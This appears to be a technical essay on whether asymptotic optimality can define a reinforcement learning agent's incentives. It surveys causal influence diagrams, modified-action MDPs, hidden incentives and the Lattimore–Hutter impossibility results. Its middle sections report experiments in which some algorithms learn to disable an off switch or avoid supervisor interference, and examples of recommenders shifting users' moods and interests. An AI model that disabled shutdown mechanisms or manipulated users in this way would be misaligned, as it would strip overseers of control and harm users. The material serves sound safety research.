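# Asymptotic optimality as a definition of what a reinforcement learning agent is incentivized to do

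## Learning agents, value, and what it means to have an incentive

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Theorists judge such agents by several standards. One of them, asymptotic optimality, concerns only the long run. An agent meets it if its performance approaches, over time, the best that any rule of behavior could achieve from the agent's current situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong and a weak version of the property in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

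AI safety researchers often discuss incentives. For example, a recommender system may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, or a capable agent may have an incentive to tamper with the program that computes its reward. Such claims need a rule that settles when they are true, and asymptotic optimality is a candidate. Under this rule, an agent has an incentive to do whatever an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to do. The literature contains definitions of both asymptotic optimality and incentives, but the link between them is a reconstruction, and it is not obvious that they fit. Lattimore and Hutter wanted a way to grade learning agents, so they had no reason to consider incentives when choosing a limit or a comparison that starts from the agent's current situation.

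### The setting

At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the finite record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy maps each history to an action or to probabilities over actions. An environment assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1 loses little generality, since any bounded reward can be rescaled to fit that range without changing which policies are best.

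In this framework, a learning agent follows a single policy throughout, even though it is natural to picture it switching policies as it improves. A policy is a rule that maps histories to actions. The history contains all the data the agent has ever had, so the rule already includes whatever the agent's learning algorithm would do with those data. The policy therefore covers the whole learning process, including the agent's early mistakes.

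Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is Markov, meaning that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. An Atari game comes close to this if the last four frames count as a single observation, but an environment with a customer who remembers how the agent treated her last month does not. Most work also often assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that an experimenter will reset the game. General reinforcement learning makes none of these assumptions. The agent has one uninterrupted life, an action may matter ten thousand steps later, and some actions have consequences that no later action can undo. The main remaining assumption is that the true environment belongs to some countable class, typically the class of all environments that a computer program could simulate. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial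 Intelligence* (2025) notes that without simplifications such as the Markov property, it is difficult to prove that an agent converges to anything good.

### Value and the effective horizon

To compare policies one needs a number. Let γ_k be the weight on the reward at step k, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum, and let Γ_t be the total weight from step t onward. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, from the history before step t, is

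$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\, r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big].$$

The value of a policy from a given history is its expected future reward, discounted and then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The optimal value is the highest value any policy could achieve from that history, and the value gap is the optimal value minus the value of the agent's own policy. The discount weights are usually geometric, γ_k = γ^k for some constant γ below 1. Rescaling then means multiplying by 1 − γ and restarting the discount at every step, which is how Kim and Lee (2026) write value in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

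Lattimore and Hutter include the factor 1/Γ_t so that values remain comparable in the limit. For example, an environment might have two levers, where lever A gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull and lever B gives 0.8. A policy that always pulls A has value 0.5 and the best policy has value 0.8, so the gap is 0.3 at every step. Without the normalizer, and with γ = 0.9, the gap is 2.7 at the first step and about 0.00008 at the hundredth, even though the policy has not improved. The gap shrinks only because the weights shrink toward zero, so every policy in every environment would converge to the optimal value, however poor its choices.

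Discounting also determines how far ahead rewards matter. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, the share of the weight beyond the next H steps is γ^H. With γ = 0.9, about 90% of the weight lies in the next 22 steps, since 0.9^22 is about 0.098. With γ = 0.99, the same share is spread over 230 steps.

These horizons stay the same as the agent ages, but other discount schemes have horizons that grow. Lattimore and Hutter consider weights of 1/(k(k+1)), for which the next 9t steps carry 90% of the weight remaining at step t. The agent's horizon is then 9,000 steps at step 1,000 and 90,000 at step 10,000. They want to allow for growing horizons partly because people tend to become less myopic as they age. Whether any agent can be asymptotically optimal also depends on whether the horizon grows. With γ = 0.9,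 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 1/38,000 of an immediate one, so a claim that the agent has an incentive to prepare for that moment is close to empty, while the same claim about an agent with a growing horizon might be true.

### AIXI

The best-known agent in this setting is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts from a prior over every computable environment, including its rewards. The prior favors simplicity by giving each environment weight in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Averaging all the environments with these weights yields one mixture environment, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in that mixture. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the environments that predicted it well, and AIXI plans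 with the updated weights. No computer can run AIXI, but Kim and Lee point out that it serves as a theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over the prior, but in any single environment another agent may well do better. AIXI is therefore optimal by construction but may still fail to learn the environment it is actually in, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that it does fail with a badly chosen prior.

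### Why "incentive" needs a definition

In logic, a semantics is a rule for when sentences of a certain form are true. A semantics of incentives is such a rule for sentences of the form "the agent has an incentive to do X". People rely on this phrase too heavily to leave its meaning to common sense.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses incentives to predict what an agent will do. It gives the example of a chess program with an incentive to capture its opponent's queen. Someone who knows nothing about the program's code can make a fair guess at its moves, provided the program is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The paper acknowledges that such predictions are imperfect.

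Researchers also use incentives to choose between designs. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, and proves that an agent trained this way has a control incentive over the current step's state and rewards but not over later ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also has a control incentive over every later state and reward. This argument for the method can be no better than the theorem's definition of "control incentive".

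Definitions of this kind have already had to change. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) defined an agent as having an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, which it cannot bring about. Their replacement counts only what the agent's decision can influence, so under it the same program has no incentive on that resignation.

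### Incentives as facts about optimal policies

Both of these papers, and most formal work on the topic since, derive incentives from optimal policies. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows stand for causal influence, with decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximizes, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. The diagram defines a specific decision problem once it is combined with the functions that link the variables and probabilities for the background factors outside the graph. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

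*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines two incentives for problems with a single decision. A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if intervening to change X would change the decision for at least one setting of the background factors. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends and school affects grades, while gender affects nothing. Every optimal predictor has to use the school, so changing a student's race would change the prediction. Race therefore has a response incentive, even though the predictor never observes it. Gender, which the predictor does observe, has none because an optimal predictor can ignore it.

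An *instrumental control incentive* concerns influence in the other direction, from the decision to the world. It exists on a variable X, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy π* there is some alternative decision d such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\,\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \text{observations}\,\big].$$

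Here U is total utility, and U with subscript X_d is the utility that would result if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. The two differ when the decision affects utility through X.

Their recommender example illustrates this, with made-up numbers. The system shows a user either a bland post or a polarizing one, and its utility is the chance of a click. The bland post leaves the user calm and gets a click 40% of the time. The polarizing post leaves the user angry, and an angry user clicks on it 60% of the time, whereas a calm user would click only 30% of the time. The optimal policy therefore shows the polarizing post, with a utility of 0.6. If the system still showed that post but the user were as calm as the bland post would have left them, utility would drop to 0.3, so there is an instrumental control incentive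 on the user's mood.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. With the same numbers, the polarizing post now yields 0.3 and the bland one 0.4, and the user's altered mood no longer affects utility. The incentive disappears, provided the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked with her original preferences.

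An instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the functions along it might not depend on their inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals.

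These definitions share what can be called the optimal-policy reading, in which an agent has an incentive to do X if optimal policies for the stated decision problem do X or gain by it. The word "every" in both definitions is strict, so a variable has no response incentive if even one optimal policy ignores it. Side effects do not count toward control. If all optimal policies happen to change a variable that contributes nothing to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable.

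### An agent that has yet to learn

"The stated decision problem" is hard to apply to a learning agent, because the agent begins without knowing its environment. As Lattimore and Hutter observe, it has to spend some time exploring, so it cannot follow the optimal policy from the start.

In the two-lever example, suppose the agent knows that A gives a reward of 0.5. It assigns probability 0.1 to B giving 0.8 and probability 0.9 to B giving nothing, and it would learn which is true by pulling B once. In fact, B gives 0.8. If the diagram contains the true rewards, every optimal policy pulls B, and the agent has an incentive to pull B.

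But the diagram can also include the agent's ignorance. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a hidden node for the unknown parameters, give it a prior, and draw no arrow from it to the decision. With γ = 0.9, trying B once and returning to A if B gives no reward is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.485. This is less than the certain 0.5 from A, so every optimal policy now pulls A forever. With γ = 0.99, the trial is worth about 0.53, so the agent should try B.

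Both diagrams are valid, but they answer different questions, and the phrase "has an incentive to pull B" is ambiguous between them. Neither diagram describes the learning process, and a real algorithm may approximate either optimum or get stuck well short of both. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) explicitly states that its diagrams show the causal structure that an algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the structure of the process that generates its data.

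Everitt and colleagues concede much of this in their 2019 paper's list of limitations. Their analysis assumes perfect rationality, which they call "almost always unrealistic", and they grant that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality. They defend the assumption on the grounds that rational behavior is an important limit point of increasing intelligence. That seems right, but more intelligence in this sense would not help the agent at the levers. A better planner with the same prior and the same discount would only compute 0.485 more reliably and keep pulling A.

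We can also define incentives using the limit of more experience instead of more intelligence, in one of two ways. On the limit reading, an agent has an incentive to do X if its learning algorithm converges to behavior that does X, so an agent that settles on lever A has an incentive to pull A. On the asymptotic-optimality reading, an agent has an incentive to do X if an asymptotically optimal agent must do X in the limit. In the lever example, this means pulling B on all but a vanishing fraction of steps, whatever the agent initially believed.

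## Defining incentives by what a learning algorithm converges to

The limit reading and the optimal-policy reading mostly agree in ordinary Markov problems, where the standard algorithms all converge to the optimal policy. They differ when something interferes between the agent's choice of an action and its effect, because some competent algorithms then converge to a different policy.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

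A safety driver may take the wheel from a self-driving car, or a worn motor may fail to carry out a robot's command. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, models both cases as a modified-action Markov decision process. This adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process. P_A gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent follows policy π, which depends only on the current state. If P_A(a | π, s) always equals π(a | s), the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model can represent a supervisor who examines what the agent would do in other states before letting it proceed.

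Three of the four algorithms that the paper compares learn a table of action values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows when action a takes effect in state s. All three adjust the table toward a solution of

$$Q(s,a) \;=\; \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. They differ in how they pick a′:

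- **Q-learning** uses whichever action has the highest value in s′. This is the Bellman optimality objective.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action would take effect. Its objective is the virtual policy value.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that does take effect in s′. Its objective is the empirical policy value.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries variations on a whole policy instead of using a table. It moves toward the variations that collect more reward, so its objective is simply to maximize reward.

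A made-up example shows how these objectives differ. A robot can enter a left room or a right room, and in either room it can press a button or wait. Waiting gives no reward, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1, and pressing the right button gives a reward of 0.6. In the left room, a supervisor turns nine out of ten presses into waits. There is no discounting.

Q-learning assigns the left room a value of 1, because pressing is the best action there and gives a reward of 1 when it takes effect. The trained robot goes left, tries to press, and gets an average reward of 0.1. Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy. Empirical Sarsa values the left room at 0.1, the average reward from the actions the robot actually executes there, so the robot goes right for a reward of 0.6. The robot trained with the evolution strategy also goes right.

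Langlois and Everitt prove the general versions of these results for agents that store their values in a table. Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the problem without any modification, provided that every action takes effect in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa has the same limit if its policy also gradually becomes greedy, meaning that it always picks the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa converges to a solution of its own equations if they have one. The paper has no such theorem for the evolution strategy, which searches locally and can get stuck in a local optimum. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent can usually meet the exploration condition by acting at random now and then, but a supervisor who always blocks an action can keep the agent from ever learning what that action does.

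### Four algorithms, two environments

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grid worlds, adapted from safety test environments that Everitt had helped design. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can move onto a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its actions then become random, and it struggles to reach the goal. The table shows what the trained policies did at their first opportunity and each algorithm's limit or objective.

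| Algorithm | Limit or objective | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Optimum of the unmodified problem | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Optimum of the unmodified problem | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Solution of its own equations, if one exists | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximization | Yes | No |

The paper's main text reports 15 training runs per algorithm and 10^8 steps, while an appendix gives 10 runs of 10^7 steps. For each algorithm, all the final policies behaved the same way. Virtual Sarsa's result on Off-Switch is the least certain, because individual runs fluctuated between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that environment. A fixed rate also doesn't meet the conditions of their theorems.

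No algorithm behaves as a designer would want in both environments. Algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, in both cases because they learn as though their chosen actions always took effect. An earlier study suggested that the relevant difference was between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy ones such as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

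How the designer records the data also matters. If the log for Whisky-Gold contains the action the agent chose, so that the drunken stumble counts as part of the environment's response, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. On the limit reading, this agent's incentive to drink therefore depends on whether an engineer logs the chosen action or the executed one. The definition correctly predicts what the agent will do, and a designer who wants an agent that neither drinks nor touches its off switch can use this dependence when deciding what to log.

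The optimal-policy reading can accommodate Q-learning, because Q-learning's limit is an optimal policy for a different decision problem. Langlois and Everitt draw that problem's diagram and read the incentives off it. The diagram contains no incentive to get around the modifications, while the diagram for reward maximization contains incentives both to steer toward states with less interference and to choose actions or policies that do not trigger it. But the environment and the rewards alone do not determine which diagram to draw. That depends on what the algorithm converges to, so the limit has to be identified first. This approach works only partly for Empirical Sarsa. Its full objective does not correspond to any well-defined optimization problem, so Langlois and Everitt can draw only a partial diagram, in which the later policy is held fixed.

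In another experiment, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation. The four algorithms reached three different policies, and only the evolution strategy found the one with the highest reward. A further experiment had three levers, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a rule that made an action less likely to take effect the more probability the policy gave it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best lever and received an average reward of −0.46, whereas the evolution strategy mostly chose the worst lever and received 0.55. A fifth algorithm, REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy's parameters to make actions that were followed by high reward more likely, split its choices almost evenly between the two better levers and received −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of what REINFORCE converges to for future work. This is a sizable gap, because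 the policy-gradient methods in wide use today descend from REINFORCE.

### Incentives that a change of algorithm reveals

The algorithms so far have differed in their update rules, but a smaller change, to the procedure that tunes a learner's settings, can also alter which incentives the learner acts on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift.

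In their terms, an incentive is *present* if the behavior would raise performance, which is close to the optimal-policy reading. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance, which is close to the limit reading. Otherwise it is *hidden*. An incentive is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behavior.

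Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tiny problems in which a learner with a revealed incentive should easily act on it. The first is a prediction task with two random targets, each with mean zero, scored by squared error. The best prediction for the present is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes the other's variance at the next step. A learner passes if it keeps predicting zero and fails if it accepts a worse score now for an easier task later.

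In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Because the discount factor is zero, only the current reward matters, so the agent should defect, and cooperating counts as failure.

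Plain gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' settings. Learners were still scored by the same loss or reward, measured at the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests. In the dilemma, they cooperated even though each had a discount factor of zero.

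Follow-up experiments point to two causes of cooperation. The first is that the outer process may optimize over a longer horizon than the learners it tunes. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized reward summed over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which a longer horizon cannot explain. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so at any given time the cooperators tend to have higher scores, and the outer process copies them.

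Q-learning can learn the same correlation without any meta-learning. With a discount factor of zero, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time, and this cooperation showed no sign of declining in runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had started the agent in the state that follows cooperation and given it one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. Without this initialization, the agent always learned to defect, so I would not treat the result as evidence about Q-learning in general.

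The same algorithm in the same environment reached different limits depending on the random seed, which raises a difficulty for defining an agent's incentive by what its algorithm converges to. A claim about the incentive then has to be about a single run or about the probability of each limit.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raises a user's interest in that topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. These shifts are built into the simulation, so the experiment tests only whether the training method amplifies them. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the user base faster and moved users' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. A countermeasure that rotates learners among copies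 of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence, worked well in the unit tests but not in the recommender.

Under the optimal-policy reading, the incentive to shift the inputs is present with or without population-based training, because the rewards and the environment are the same in both cases. The limit reading distinguishes the two cases, but under it the claim "this recommender has an incentive to change its users" is incomplete until someone specifies the whole training procedure, including the part that tunes the learning rate.

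### When the limit is missing or suboptimal

Defining incentives by what a learning algorithm converges to assumes that it converges. Langlois and Everitt give a small example in which Empirical Sarsa's equations have no solution. In one state, the agent has three actions. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy assigns probability 1 to action 3, action 2 takes effect instead.

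If the agent always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to action 3. Once it always picks action 3, the substitution takes effect and action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back. Mixing the two actions is not stable either, because action 3 is then still worth more than 2 and a greedy policy must always choose it. No policy is stable, so under the limit reading this agent has no incentive toward either action.

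*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning can also fail to converge when the environment reacts to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. One of its examples is a self-driving car. On any single day, careful driving may prevent accidents with little downside. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often, and its journeys take longer.

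Their main result concerns agents that learn action values, estimate them accurately in the limit, and eventually choose only the highest-valued actions. If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available when the environment is responding to that policy. This is because if some other action did better under the limiting policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would stop following that policy.

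A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. In Bell and colleagues' version, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. Taking one box then has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has 5 + 10p. Both boxes are always worth 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy takes both, and it earns 5. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is

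$$p\cdot 10p + (1-p)(5+10p) \;=\; 5+5p,$$

which is highest at p = 1, where the agent takes one box and earns 10. On the optimal-policy reading, the agent has an incentive to take one box. On the limit reading, an agent of this kind that converges has an incentive to take both. It is not obvious that the second answer is mistaken, since philosophers still disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable. Anyone who wants to predict what a trained Q-learner will do should prefer it in any case.

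In other problems the agent does not converge to any policy. Bell and colleagues give an example from the philosophical literature, Death in Damascus, in which the agent picks one of two cities and survives only if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An agent that picks the city with the higher estimated value, apart from a shrinking amount of random exploration, never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. Agents whose choice probabilities rise smoothly with the estimated values do better. In simulations of an asymmetric version of the problem, they reliably found the ratifiable policy if their randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which these agents almost surely fail to converge, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable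 policy when they get near it.

One could define incentives by frequencies rather than policies, and say that an agent has an incentive to do X if the long-run share of steps on which it does X approaches a positive number. Bell and colleagues prove that if the frequencies of such a mostly greedy agent converge in a one-state problem, every action with a positive long-run share must be equally good when the agent plays only that action. But the frequencies may not converge either. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win, and the opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent, simulated agents cycled among the three moves in ever longer phases, which kept shifting the frequencies. Bell and colleagues believe that this continues forever but have not proved it.

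These failures occur in agents that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues mention methods that instead predict the value of an entire policy, which could in principle avoid the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their result and implements an agent for small one-state problems, including Newcomb-like ones. The agent uses a set of possible probability distributions and plans for the lowest expected reward among them. If such methods become practical, the limit reading will assign them different incentives from agents that value actions, just as it assigned different incentives to Q-learning and evolution strategies.

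### Agents that should never settle

An agent may also fail to converge because converging would make it perform worse. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a class of problems in which all the best agents keep adapting forever. Its example is a grid world that switches at random among ten layouts, with a 0.1% chance of switching at each step and no signal to tell the agent which layout is active. The paper compares two Q-learners over 250 runs, one that reduces its learning rate to zero over time and one that holds it constant. The learner with the constant rate received more reward, since whatever policy the other had settled on was soon wrong for the current layout.

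The constant-rate learner has no limit if "behavior" means a fixed rule from grid squares to moves. But the learner as a whole is also a single policy over histories, and in that sense it has followed the same rule since its first step. Abel and colleagues define whether an agent ever stops searching relative to a chosen set of basic behaviors, which they call a basis. Any agent has trivially settled relative to a basis that contains the agent itself. They reply that the choice of basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because engineers already work with a natural one, such as all the settings of a particular neural network's weights. This is a good defense of their definition of continual learning, but a weaker one for a definition of incentives, because two people could agree on everything an agent will ever do and still, by choosing different bases, disagree about whether it has a limit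 that defines its incentive.

Abel and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent eventually settles. The limit reading is still meaningful, since a claim can be true even if no one has a method to check it. But it is useful for prediction only where someone has proved a convergence theorem, and most of the theorems above assume a table of values and endless exploration.

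*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence for agents with finite memory. An agent's behavior has converged once the number of internal states needed to reproduce the rest of its behavior can no longer fall. This number is never below one, so every such agent eventually converges. An agent that alternates between two levers forever needs two states, and it counts as converged even though it never settles on a lever. The definition therefore covers agents that don't converge in the ordinary sense, but it specifies only how many states their remaining behavior requires, not what that behavior is. What standard agents converge to in general environments is, in the paper's words, an "open (and perhaps unanswerable)" question.

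The same paper separately defines convergence in performance by how much the agent's expected reward still varies between visits to the same internal state. In general environments, either kind of convergence can come first, so an agent's performance may settle while its behavior is still changing. The limit reading depends on behavior, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's criterion depends only on performance and can therefore apply to agents whose behavior never settles.

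## Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter define asymptotic optimality in terms of the value gap, the difference in value between the best available policy and the agent's own. The strong version requires this gap to go to zero as time goes on, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over the agent's life so far go to zero.

### The two definitions

Fix a countable class of environments and a discount function. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment ν in the class,

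$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment ν in the class,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The strong version implies the weak one, because if a sequence goes to zero, its running average does too. In both versions, a single policy has to succeed in every environment in the class, and the agent is not told in advance which one it is in. The history is the one the agent has produced, so past losses do not count against it, and an agent stuck in a trap can satisfy both definitions.

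*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two levers with random rewards. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and lever 0 with probability 1/3; otherwise the reward is 0. The best policy always pulls lever 1 and has a value of 2/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's probability of pulling lever 1 to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only that the share of steps on which it pulls lever 1 approaches 1.

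Suppose an agent pulls lever 1 at every step except those whose number is a perfect square, where it mistakenly pulls lever 0. It makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps and a million in the first trillion. The agent is weakly optimal because the share of steps that are mistakes tends to zero. With γ = 0.9, its average value gap over the first million steps is about 0.0003. It is not strongly optimal, because each mistake loses an expected 1/3 on a step that carries a tenth of the weight, so the gap returns to at least 1/30 at every perfect square.

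Suppose instead that the agent pulls lever 0 with probability 1/t at step t. It should make about 14 mistakes in the first million steps, and it too will make infinitely many, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound. This agent is still strongly optimal, because value is an expectation over what the agent is about to do, and the chance that it is about to make a mistake shrinks to zero. The strong version therefore allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as the probability of making one tends to zero.

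Lattimore and Hutter consider the strong definition natural and concede that the weak one is more arbitrary. They could have demanded, for example, that the number of serious errors in n steps grow more slowly than log n. They chose the most lenient version they thought made sense, and found that even this is too demanding for some discount functions.

### What no policy can do

Their main negative result, Theorem 8, concerns the class of all deterministic computable environments, with a discount function that a program can compute. It has three parts:

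1. No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. If the discount weights are 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

This theorem considers only deterministic policies, which assign one action to each history. Leike (2016) stresses in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the limits on strong optimality and on far-sighted discounting hold only for these policies.

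The proof of part 1 starts with an environment in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. The best policy always plays up and has a value of 1/2. If π is strongly optimal, its value here approaches 1/2. A block is a run of steps that carries just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, a block is three steps long. If π plays down for a whole block, its value at the start of that block is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. If this happened infinitely often, π's value could not approach 1/2, so there must be some step T after which π never plays down for a whole block.

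A second environment is identical until step T. After T, up still gives 1/2 and down still gives nothing, but once the agent has played down for a whole block, every further down gives a reward of 1. Since π never completes a block, it receives the same rewards in both environments and cannot tell them apart. Its value in the second environment is at most 1/2. A policy that always plays down has a value of at least 3/4, because it gives up only the first quarter of the weight. The value gap therefore never falls below 1/4, so π is not strongly optimal.

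Lattimore and Hutter conclude that strong optimality essentially requires exploration to end, after which the environment can change without the agent noticing. But the proof rules out only exploration in whole blocks of steps. If the horizon grows with age, a single step eventually carries almost no weight, so a deterministic agent can keep running isolated experiments forever and still be strongly optimal. For example, with weights of 1/(k(k+1)), an agent that takes the wrong action at every time step that is a perfect square is strongly optimal in the bandit problem. However, isolated experiments would never reveal the reward in the second environment.

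Part 2 has a shorter proof. For any computable policy π, there is an environment that computes what π would do after each history and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. This environment is computable because π is. The best policy has a value of 1 and π has a value of 0 at every step, so the average gap is 1. The argument does not apply to an incomputable π, because the environment would also be incomputable and so fall outside the class.

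Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they think it unlikely. Their construction does not directly apply, because an environment cannot predict a coin toss. But a small change extends it to any policy whose action probabilities a program can calculate. If there are two actions, the environment can reward whichever one the policy is less likely to take. The policy's expected reward is then at most about 1/2, while the best policy gets 1.

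It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy and is designed to defeat it, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the world is not generally adversarial in this way. An environment that contains another learning agent might be, and they suggest that the result could be an endless race toward greater complexity. The problem can disappear for a smaller class of environments. In their example, a program with a source of random numbers can be weakly optimal for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, predictable transitions and rational rewards.

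Part 3 concerns agents whose horizon grows in proportion to their age. Such an agent cares about rewards that it can unlock only by exploring from some step t until step 2t. By the end of that period it has spent half its life exploring, which noticeably lowers its average value. If it does this infinitely often, the average gap cannot converge to zero. If it eventually stops, there is an environment in which one more such period would unlock a reward of 1, and the gap stays at 1/8 or more. Leike reports a more general result from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

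### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and wrote about it further in 2013. Learning agents often fail because they stop exploring too early, but many people had expected a Bayesian agent to avoid this, since it weighs the downsides of exploring against the expected benefit.

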